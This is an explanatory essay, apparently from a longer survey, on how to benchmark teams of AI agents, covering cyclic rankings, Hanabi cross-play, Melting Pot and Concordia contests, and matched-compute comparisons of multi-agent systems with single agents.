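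Moving a test into a common library requires careful checking against the original. According to its documentation, MASEval's version of MultiAgentBench, the test by Zhu and colleagues, is a beta whose results nobody has yet validated against the original. It uses a copy of the original code with bugs fixed, and the Minecraft scenario, which decided the overall winner in the original results, is untested. The communication score works with only one type of adapter unless users add the missing records themselves. Until someone completes the validation, scores from the two versions are not results on the same benchmark. The developers ask for donations of computing time, which suggests that cost contributes to the delay.

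*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) addresses a broader problem, the "integration tax". Platforms for running agent benchmarks, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, Harbor and OpenEnv, each have their own interface, so someone has to write a separate connector for every pair of benchmark and platform. 300 benchmarks and five platforms would need 1,500 connectors, or 305 if they all followed one standard.

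CUBE is a proposal for such a standard. It specifies how a program lists a benchmark's tasks, starts a task, carries out an agent's actions and retrieves the score. It also specifies how a benchmark declares the computing resources it needs. A public registry lists the benchmarks that comply. Each must include a few trial tasks and a scripted agent that solves them, so that users can check their installation without paying for a language model.

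Lacoste and colleagues expect adoption to be difficult because platforms have little reason to support CUBE until many benchmarks use it, and benchmark authors have little reason to use it until platforms support it. The group planned to recruit some platforms early and convert popular benchmarks itself, aiming to reach critical mass by the end of 2026. The AI Alliance's post lists ten converted benchmarks out of the 307. CUBE also has a rival standard, AgentBeats, in which a judge agent runs each test.

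CUBE would not give the field a common test even if everyone adopted it, because two groups could both comply and still choose different tasks, team sizes and budgets. Lacoste and colleagues argue against settling on a small set of benchmarks. They think researchers would fit their agents to those environments, and that such sets "calcify" and stop reflecting real use. The evidence from earlier benchmarks is mixed. Models learned shortcuts from MNLI, which supports the worry, but ImageNet's rankings held up well on new images. A common interface would still make it easier for groups to run each other's tests.

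### Who could set a standard

The organizers of earlier shared tests had more control. DARPA required the laboratories in its speech program to use the common task method. ImageNet's organizers could not compel anyone to use their test, but they judged a yearly contest.

The current projects mostly offer tools and invite people to use them. The South Korean company NAVER supported MASEval. The AI Alliance names ServiceNow, Silverstream.ai and NVIDIA as CUBE's main institutions, and the project has nearly 30 co-authors, many of them at universities. Lacoste and colleagues write that their goal is shared infrastructure, "not a mandate on how to do research." AgentBeats supports competitions, but it hosts more than 250 benchmarks in 17 domains, which divides entrants among many tests.

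No test for teams of language-model agents has become standard, and a plausible reason is that no organizer picks one task and referees it. This is still conjecture, because ImageNet became a standard without a funder's authority, helped by training images that researchers wanted for their own work. Most tests for teams of agents offer entrants little besides a score.

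## Why is a team harder to test than an image classifier?

A photograph of a whippet in ImageNet has the same label whichever classifier is tested, so one classifier's score doesn't depend on the others. An agent in a team has no such fixed correct answer, because its best action depends on what the other agents do.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver keeps either left or right. If both follow the same convention, they pass and each scores 10. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. If a share p of the drivers in a population keep left, an agent that always keeps left has an average score of

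10·p + 0·(1 − p) = 10p

Suppose a driving agent scores 10 when it keeps to the same side as the driver it meets and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that always keeps left averages 9 in a population where 90 percent of drivers keep left and 1 where 10 percent do. An agent that always keeps right averages 1 and 9 in the same two populations. Each agent's score therefore depends partly on the population it is tested in.

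Image tests also depend on someone's choice of images. Models lost accuracy on the new ImageNet test set, but their ranking hardly changed. By contrast, the ranking of the two driving agents reverses when the population changes, even though both drive equally well.

### Teams that beat one another in a cycle

A leaderboard ranks systems in a single order, but competing teams may not have one. Suppose team A beats team B in 99 percent of their matches, B beats C just as often, and C beats A just as often, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each team wins half its matches overall. Any ranking of the three puts a team above one that nearly always beats it.

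Real programs can form such cycles. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined one among three programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network, and the third was a program called Zen. They compared the actual results with the predictions of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo gives each player i a single rating rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

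1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

so a player rated 200 points higher should win about 76 percent of the time.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Elo picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings, because one number per player can't represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried a version of Elo with extra numbers for each player, which picked the right favorite every time. The extra numbers help predict matches, but they don't determine who should be first on a leaderboard.

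Another weakness of average results is that they depend on which other teams enter. If an exact copy of team C joins the cycle above, team A faces one team it usually beats and two it usually loses to, so its average win rate falls to about 34 percent. Team B's rises to about 66 percent, which puts B in the lead even though no team has become better or worse.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect. The method has three steps:

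1. Convert each win rate pᵢⱼ into log-odds, aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)). A win rate of 99 percent becomes 4.6, 50 percent becomes 0, and 1 percent becomes −4.6.
2. Find a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a mixture. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture, nᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of agent j.

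With three teams in a cycle, each gets a weight of one-third. When the copy of C enters, the two Cs split C's weight and get one-sixth each. Team A's score is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0. All four teams score 0, so the copy no longer affects the result. If one team is more likely than not to beat each of the others, it gets all the weight.

However, the scores can change abruptly. Suppose A beats B 82 percent of the time, B beats C 82 percent of the time, and C beats A slightly more than half the time. All three score 0. If C instead beats A slightly less than half the time, all the weight moves to A, and B drops to about −1.5, a clear last place, even though the results of its own matches haven't changed.

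Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge other limits of Nash averaging. It works only with the agents it is given, so a poor selection produces a poor ranking. It also keeps users from choosing the weights, though they may have good reason to prefer different ones. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may rank agents on only a few of the tasks and can't give important tasks more weight. Nash averaging therefore guards well against duplicates, but it doesn't identify which opponents matter in practice.

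### When agents want different things

Unlike agents that share a goal, agents with partly conflicting goals may not agree on what a good result is. Suppose two agents can choose one of three plans together, and each prefers any of them to no agreement. They may still disagree about which plan is best.

| Plan | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Sum | Product | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
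| X | 11 | 2 | **13** | 22 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Switching between any two of these plans makes one agent worse off. Plan X has the highest total benefit (utilitarian welfare), Y the highest product of the benefits (Nash welfare), and Z the highest benefit to the worse-off agent (Rawlsian welfare). More data can't settle which plan a test should reward, because the three measures reflect different views of fairness.

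Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (*Melting Pot Contest*, 2024) faced this choice when they organized a competition for agents with mixed motives. They defined social welfare as the sum of all agents' rewards, and explained that they chose this measure for simplicity, not because they thought it was the best. They also used only situations where an agent could reach its own goals while raising that sum. This makes scoring easier but leaves out some of the hardest conflicts.

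### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

Programs trained by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, have beaten the best people at chess and Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success may not extend to teamwork. In a competitive game, an agent trained against a strong opponent gains when a person makes a mistake. In their small example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. When the two share a reward, an unexpected move by the partner can ruin the agent's plan. In the cooperative version of the example, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1.

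Even a partner who makes no mistakes can cause this problem. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together, a method called self-play, settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Strangers who choose among the nine at random match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play teaches agents to avoid it.

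Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell one another the color or rank of cards, and try to play each of five colors in order from one to five, for a perfect score of 25. Two agents trained together can invent a code. In one case, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", but a partner trained separately took the hint to mean "play your second card".

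The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed (the starting point for the random numbers used in training). They measured self-play, in which an agent plays with itself, and cross-play, in which it plays with the other 11 agents trained by the same method. SAD is an existing training method, and the auxiliary task teaches an agent to predict whether its cards are playable. Other-play, the new method, shuffles the names of the colors separately for each player during training, so a code based on a particular color stops working.

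| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. The four methods would have looked almost equally good on a leaderboard based on self-play, even though agents trained with SAD alone could hardly play with one another.

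The ranking of two methods can also reverse between self-play and cross-play. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares other-play with a newer method that discourages agents from relying on conventions. Other-play scored higher in self-play, with 23.98 points against 20.52, but the newer method scored higher in cross-play, with 20.41 against 17.36.

Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no people, but it is only a rough guide to how an agent will do with them. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club and had each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier work. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that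 shared its design and training method and differed only in their random seed. Those partners were probably much more like it than the club members were. The matter was still open in August 2026, when *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examined how sensitive such training methods are to details of their implementation.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. They used five kitchens, most of them designed to make coordination difficult. In one, the cooks must travel around a ring-shaped corridor and collide if they go in opposite directions.

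The researchers compared three kinds of agent: one that learned by self-play, one that trained with a small population of agents, and one that trained with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, built the human model from one part of the recordings, and used the rest to build a separate simulated partner for testing. They then recruited 60 people online, and each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens.

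The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those two in the other two kitchens. Its lead across all five was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the self-play agent and p < 0.01 against the population-trained agent). In the ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to adapt to the person's route when it carried onions.

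The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulations with a model of a person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around the agents' habits, which their simulated person could not do. A human partner can therefore raise an agent's score by adapting to it.

The result also depended on which games were included. The researchers had excluded games in which participants seemed to be testing the agent's limits, mostly by watching it or getting in its way. When they put those games back, the lead over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding uncooperative partners is reasonable when measuring cooperation with people who are trying, but an agent sold to the public will also have to deal with people who aren't.

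Even cooperative people differ. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen and followed a variety of conventions. One of the four agents tested had trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions, and it scored higher with these people than an expert human partner did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent adds onions to the tomatoes anyway and ruins the order. A test with partners who only want the highest score would not reveal this failure.

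### Learning about a partner during play

The Hanabi experiments test zero-shot coordination, in which an agent meets a new partner and can't change what it learned in training. In a related problem, ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it has never met and learns how they behave as they work together. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot joining an existing soccer team. They add that ad hoc teammates can be of any kind, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes that every partner has also prepared to play with strangers.

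Which of two agents scores higher can depend on how much time they have to learn about their partners. Suppose half the drivers on the narrow road always keep left and the other half always keep right. An agent that always keeps left averages 5. An agent that guesses at the first meeting and then copies its partner's previous choice averages 5 on the first meeting and scores 10 on every later one, so it averages 9.5 over ten meetings with the same driver. The two agents would get the same average score in a test with one meeting per partner.

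The copying agent can still fail when paired with a copy of itself. If the two start on mismatched sides, each switches to the side the other has just left, and they block each other every time. This happens half the time, so they average only 5 however long they play. A test of adaptive agents therefore needs both fixed partners and adaptive ones.

### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is the most developed attempt to build such variety into a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) objected that existing tests were not designed mainly to measure performance in new situations. Building a new game for every test is slow, so they created new situations by changing the other players.

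One of its games is Clean Up, in which seven players harvest fruit near a river. The fruit stops growing when the river gets too dirty. Cleaning helps everyone, but a player who cleans has less time to harvest. A test in this game works as follows:

1. Entrants train a group of agents, called the focal population. They can use the game's physical world, called the substrate, as much as they like.
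2. The benchmark's designers separately train a background population of bots. The focal agents don't meet these bots in training, so the bots serve the same purpose as a held-out test set.
3. The designers combine a substrate with a background population to make a test scenario. Focal agents may be in the majority, with a few unfamiliar visitors (resident mode), or may themselves be the visitors (visitor mode).
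4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. With m focal agents and Rᵢ for the reward of agent i, it is (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, averaged over repeated games. The bots' rewards don't count.

Leibo and colleagues justify the two modes with an example about self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to work in both cases. Another kind of scenario fills every position with copies of one focal agent, to check what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

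To make a bot, designers decide how it should behave and then reward it in training for behaving that way. For more complicated behavior, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. For example, one bot in the game Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning. The designers then test each bot in 10 to 30 games and discard any that don't behave as intended.

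The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on it, each in a selfish version that maximized an agent's own reward and a prosocial version that maximized the group's. In the games Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish ones, but their test scores were closer to those of an agent that acted at random. They had met only cooperative partners in training, so uncooperative bots could take advantage of them. Training scores alone would not have shown this weakness. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

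The rules also favor some kinds of team over others. Each focal player is drawn independently from the population, so a developer can't send in one cleaner and four harvesters. Leibo and colleagues did this on purpose, because a team of specialists may fail if one is missing. The rule suits cars from different owners better than it suits a software team whose developer chooses the agents.

### The Melting Pot and Concordia contests

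A 2023 contest tested Melting Pot with outside entrants. Trivedi and colleagues chose four substrates, published 22 scenarios for development and kept 51 for the final evaluation. Of the 73 teams that submitted agents during development, 23 reached the final stage, and eight of those scored higher than the organizers' best baseline.

A later analysis gives reasons to doubt that these results show progress in cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the entrants' abilities from their results and from labels showing which kinds of cooperation each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner had used hand-written rules for each substrate. The estimates depend on how accurately people labeled the scenarios,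 and Tešić and colleagues recommend better labels, but they suggest that the ranking did not reflect cooperation alone.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a hand-written entry that finished among the top six. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began by turning and firing a harmless marking beam in a preset sequence. They identified any neighbor that didn't do the same as a background bot and tried to attack it. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water became the first cleaners. Using held-out bots could not prevent this coordination, because focal agents can still recognize each other. The private signal resembles the codes that Hanabi agents invent in self-play, and it works in any scenario with at least two focal agents.

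The held-out scenarios used in the final were also partly familiar. They came from the same general classes as the public ones, and for ten days before the final, teams could adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51. The contest therefore tested agents well with new examples of familiar types of partner, but gave weaker evidence about entirely new types.

A 2024 contest applied the same approach to language-model agents, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. The five settings included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, and workers deciding whether to strike. Every entry ran on the same language model,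 Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams couldn't win by using a better model. Teams supplied only the surrounding software.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest, and only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' baseline. Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the abilities it required. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior.

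Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues say the gap may mean that entrants had fitted their agents to the development scenarios, a problem that testing with held-out partners should reveal. The low average is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026, because Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024.

The best entries then played one another, so each finalist's partners depended partly on who else had entered. The organizers ranked agents by Elo and by several voting methods that handle cycles differently. The same three agents ranked highest under every method, so the choice of method probably didn't determine the leaders. However, they might not lead with other partners.

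### Who chooses the partners?

Testing agents with held-out partners reveals which ones can cooperate only with copies of themselves or with bots they trained with. But the benchmark's designers still have to decide which partners to hold out and how much each should count. In the driving example, even if the other drivers are hidden from the agent's developer, the designers must choose whether 90 percent or 10 percent of them keep left.

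One partner can greatly change a group's cross-play score. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst of the 12 Hanabi agents trained with SAD and the auxiliary task, the group's score rose from 17.65 to 21.09. Removing the worst agent from the group that also used other-play raised its score only from 22.07 to 22.49. Removing these two agents cut the second group's lead from 4.4 points to 1.4, without any change in how either group was trained.

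The bots that Melting Pot's designers choose to train can affect an agent's score. Of the nine public Clean Up scenarios in the 2023 contest, five involved bots that reciprocate, one had an altruistic population, one had visitors who never helped, and two had populations that took turns. An agent that never cleans should do well among altruists and badly among bots that wait for others to start. Replacing some of the reciprocating bots with altruists would therefore raise its average score.

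Designers could base the mixture of test partners on the place where an agent will work. That is feasible for a warehouse with known robots, but much harder for an agent that will meet the public. Nash averaging weights the partners without relying on a designer's preferences, but it can't add a missing type of partner, and it favors the strongest opponents, which may not be the ones an agent meets most often.

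Partners also become outdated. Leibo and colleagues suggest adding newer agents to the background populations as learning methods improve. This would keep the test challenging, but scores against 2021 bots would not be comparable with scores against 2026 bots. Benchmark organizers could keep the old scenarios as a fixed version and report the new ones separately, though this would require more test runs.

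It also helps to publish the score with each kind of partner alongside the average. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) does this, with separate columns for Color Bot, Rank Bot and Clone Bot. Clone Bot learned from records of human play, so a reader who expects mostly human partners can look at its column first. The researchers still choose the partners, but readers can decide how much weight to give each one.

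## How can a test separate coordination from individual skill and extra computation?

Even with well-chosen partners, a team's score depends on its members' ability and on how much computation they use, as well as on how well they work together. Suppose an agent solves 30 percent of a set of programming problems. Five copies of it then try every problem without exchanging messages, and a checker picks out a correct program if any of the five has written one. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with a probability of 0.7⁵, so the share of problems the group solves is

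1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The group does nearly three times as well as one agent without any coordination.

This result depends on the checker. If the five agents had to vote, and all the wrong agents gave the same wrong answer, at least three would need to be right, which happens only 16 percent of the time. The result also assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If the agent always solves the same 30 percent of the problems and never solves the others, five copies still solve 30 percent. Researchers therefore have to run the five separate attempts, because they can't calculate the combined result from one agent's score.

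### Matching the budget

In a matched-budget comparison, a team and a single agent may spend the same computation. The single agent can use its share to think longer or to make several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses such attempts to split a team's lead over one quick answer into two parts:

team − one answer = (many separate answers − one answer) + (team − many separate answers)

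A test can split a multi-agent system's gain over a single answer into what extra attempts achieve without communication and what remains for coordination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this split to an earlier study of debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, a majority vote among five answers 74.7 percent, and a debate among five agents 71.5 percent. Debate therefore did better than a single answer but about three points worse than voting. The votes were the debaters' answers before the debate began, so debating took more computation and made the result worse.

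The team and the separate agents it is compared with don't have to use exactly the same amount of computation. To show that coordination helps, the team must beat separate agents that used at least as much as it did. Failing to beat separate agents that used no more than it did is enough to rule out a benefit. The result is inconclusive if the team beats agents that used less computation or loses to agents that used more.

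A test must also define what counts as resource use. *PACE* lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or checkers. Five agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent but use more tokens, so researchers should state before seeing the results which resources they will match.

Matching the number of agents doesn't match the number of tokens, because debaters also read one another's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read the others' latest messages each time, the debate costs as much as

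KT + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

separate answers, where r is the fraction of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, that comes to 15 + 20 = 35 answers. A vote among five would be a weak baseline for such a debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a five-agent, three-round debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice exam questions. The debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers and scored 56.7 percent, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference, debate minus vote, runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could still have had a small benefit. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions, while five separate answers agreed on a wrong one for 2.4 percent.

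*PACE* also reexamines nine published studies. A team outperformed a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the team was compared with several separate answers instead. Most of those 53 original leads were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these counts don't show how common the problem is in the whole literature.

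Even when agents win at a matched budget, the information they exchange may not be the reason. In another *PACE* experiment, five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw four criteria that favored a wrong candidate, and each saw two of six further criteria that favored the right one. A single agent that saw all the criteria was right 92.5 percent of the time. Debate succeeded 18.2 percent of the time, and a vote among 30 separate answers, which used nearly the same number of tokens, succeeded only 1.0 percent of the time. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other problems, the success rate rose to 24.8 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Debate had apparently helped by making the agents doubt their wrong choice, and hardly at all by letting them pool evidence.

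### Teams in 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares one agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. The centralized design has an orchestrator, the decentralized design lets agents debate, and the hybrid design combines the two. Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and each team the same maximum number of reasoning steps in total, so each team member got fewer than the single agent did. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and its expanded version covers 260 configurations, with nine models and six benchmarks.

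The table gives the average success rate of one agent, and the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
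| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

On Finance Agent, one member of a team could read news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. PlanCraft's tasks don't divide like this. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

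Working in parallel seems to explain most of the gain on Finance Agent. Every team design improved on the single agent by at least 57 percent, including the independent one, whose agents never communicate. The centralized design's 80.8 percent gain therefore can't all be due to coordination. Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent. By the rule in *PACE*, the extra tokens make the teams' losses on PlanCraft stronger evidence and their gains on Finance Agent weaker evidence.

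Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of more agents is

0.040 − 0.236·P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent.

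The threshold is highly uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that term alone across the interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues' own correction for related results, and that they offer the threshold as a practical rule. The table also has exceptions on both sides of 45 percent. Still, *TeamBench* (2026), which enforces separate roles for agents, found the same general pattern, with teams helping when single agents struggled and hurting when single agents already did well.

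### What an R² of 0.373 permits one to conclude

Kim and colleagues measured how well their formula predicts results by fitting it to four-fifths of the configurations, predicting the rest, and repeating this until they had predicted every configuration. The cross-validated R² compares the errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is an actual score, ŷᵢ the predicted score and ȳ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives about 0. A value of 0.373 means that the formula removed 37.3 percent of the squared error. The typical error shrinks by the square root, to about 79 percent of its former size. If scores typically lie 20 points from the average, the predictions will typically be about 16 points off.

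This is good evidence that the formula captures something about performance on these six benchmarks, but the formula is far too imprecise to predict a particular team's score. The result also provides little evidence about coordination. A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding the single agent's score, measures of coordination such as message density and redundancy, and the interactions among all these factors raised that value by only 0.013, far less than its standard deviation of 0.170 across fifths of the data. The result also doesn't show how well the formula would work on a new kind of task, because the predicted configurations came from the same six benchmarks.

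Kim and colleagues report that their method picked the best design for 87 percent of the configurations it had not seen, compared with 20 percent for random choice. Picking the best design doesn't require predicting scores accurately. Someone who can't predict whether a team will score 30 or 45 percent on PlanCraft may still predict that a single agent would do better. The method is more useful for choosing a design on a familiar kind of task than for explaining how coordination affects performance.

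### Single agents at equal or lower cost

Several studies in 2026 found that teams did no better than a single agent that was allowed comparable spending. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team would produce from C. Then

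I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; M) is the amount of information that M carries about Y. A summary of a file can't reveal more about a case than the file itself. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of C. In practice, language models overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the material could do better.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, using four models and giving a single agent and five team designs the same total allowance of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and the best team design 38.0 percent. With 100 tokens, the best team design averaged 37.0 percent and the single agent 29.0 percent, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models hardly reason with so few tokens. At all higher budgets, they report, a single agent was the best system or statistically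 tied with the best. They also found that the budget setting for Google's Gemini models does not reliably control how much reasoning the models do, so the budgets are less closely matched for those models.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods that design a team automatically with a majority vote among five answers from one model. The vote generally beat the automatic teams on science questions, software repair and web research, although some of the teams cost ten times as much. Teams did bring a significant gain for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on very hard mathematics problems. The paper also introduced a task in which agents search long price tables and calculate several investors' profits, and tested a team designed for it by hand. That team beat both the vote and the automatic designs with most models. The results are therefore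 strong evidence against current automatic designs but not against teams in general.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) present BenchAgent, a framework that runs different teams with the same model, tools and scoring. They compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 and 3,302 questions in each of three runs. They limited the steps an agent could take but not the tokens it could use. The last column of the table below applies *PACE*'s rule to their results.

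| System | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one agent | Does the team's organization help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | Undecided, higher score but more tokens |
| One agent | 76.7% | 1 | – |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | No |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | No |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | Undecided, lower score but fewer tokens |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | Undecided, lower score but fewer tokens |
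| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | Undecided, lower score but fewer tokens |

About two points of EvoAgent's three-point lead over the single agent came from one benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles. On GAIA's tool-use questions, EvoAgent fell slightly behind the single agent, while Jarvis came first with 46.7 percent against the single agent's 37.6. Jarvis also used 28 percent fewer tokens, so a larger token budget can't explain its lead. That result comes from one run on 165 questions.

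Two other papers also found no advantage in using separate agents. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents scored 0.185 on a simulated shopping task and a single agent scored 0.245, although the team made more model calls. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), so the result is better evidence that the team had no large advantage than that it did worse. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one model playing all the roles in turn, within a single conversation, matched teams built from copies of that model and cost less. Dividing the work into roles may help in such cases even though separate agents don't.

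### Five agents that matched thirty-three

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from communication on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Newer models do well on these games, so they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished fewer than 1 percent of them on its own, to leave room for improvement.

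The agents in a team were identical and had no assigned roles. They worked at the same time, wrote findings and failures in a shared log, and were told to try different approaches. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. The baseline was the same number of agents working separately. In both setups, a game counted as solved if any agent finished it.

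| Agents | Separate agents | Communicating team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, so the middle columns don't compare them at equal token counts. The last column is more convincing, because 13 separate agents only equaled the team of three despite using 3.8 times as many tokens, and 33 only equaled the team of five despite using 4.9 times as many.

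Two of the 25 games account for nearly nine-tenths of the five-agent team's gain. In one of them, LP85, single agents failed all 64 attempts, while the team succeeded in 65 percent of its trials. Zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6 percent. At that rate, at least one of five separate agents would solve the game 21 percent of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the team's result. Most of the other games were too hard for any number of these agents, and the general claim that a team performs as well as several times as many separate agents rests on very few games.

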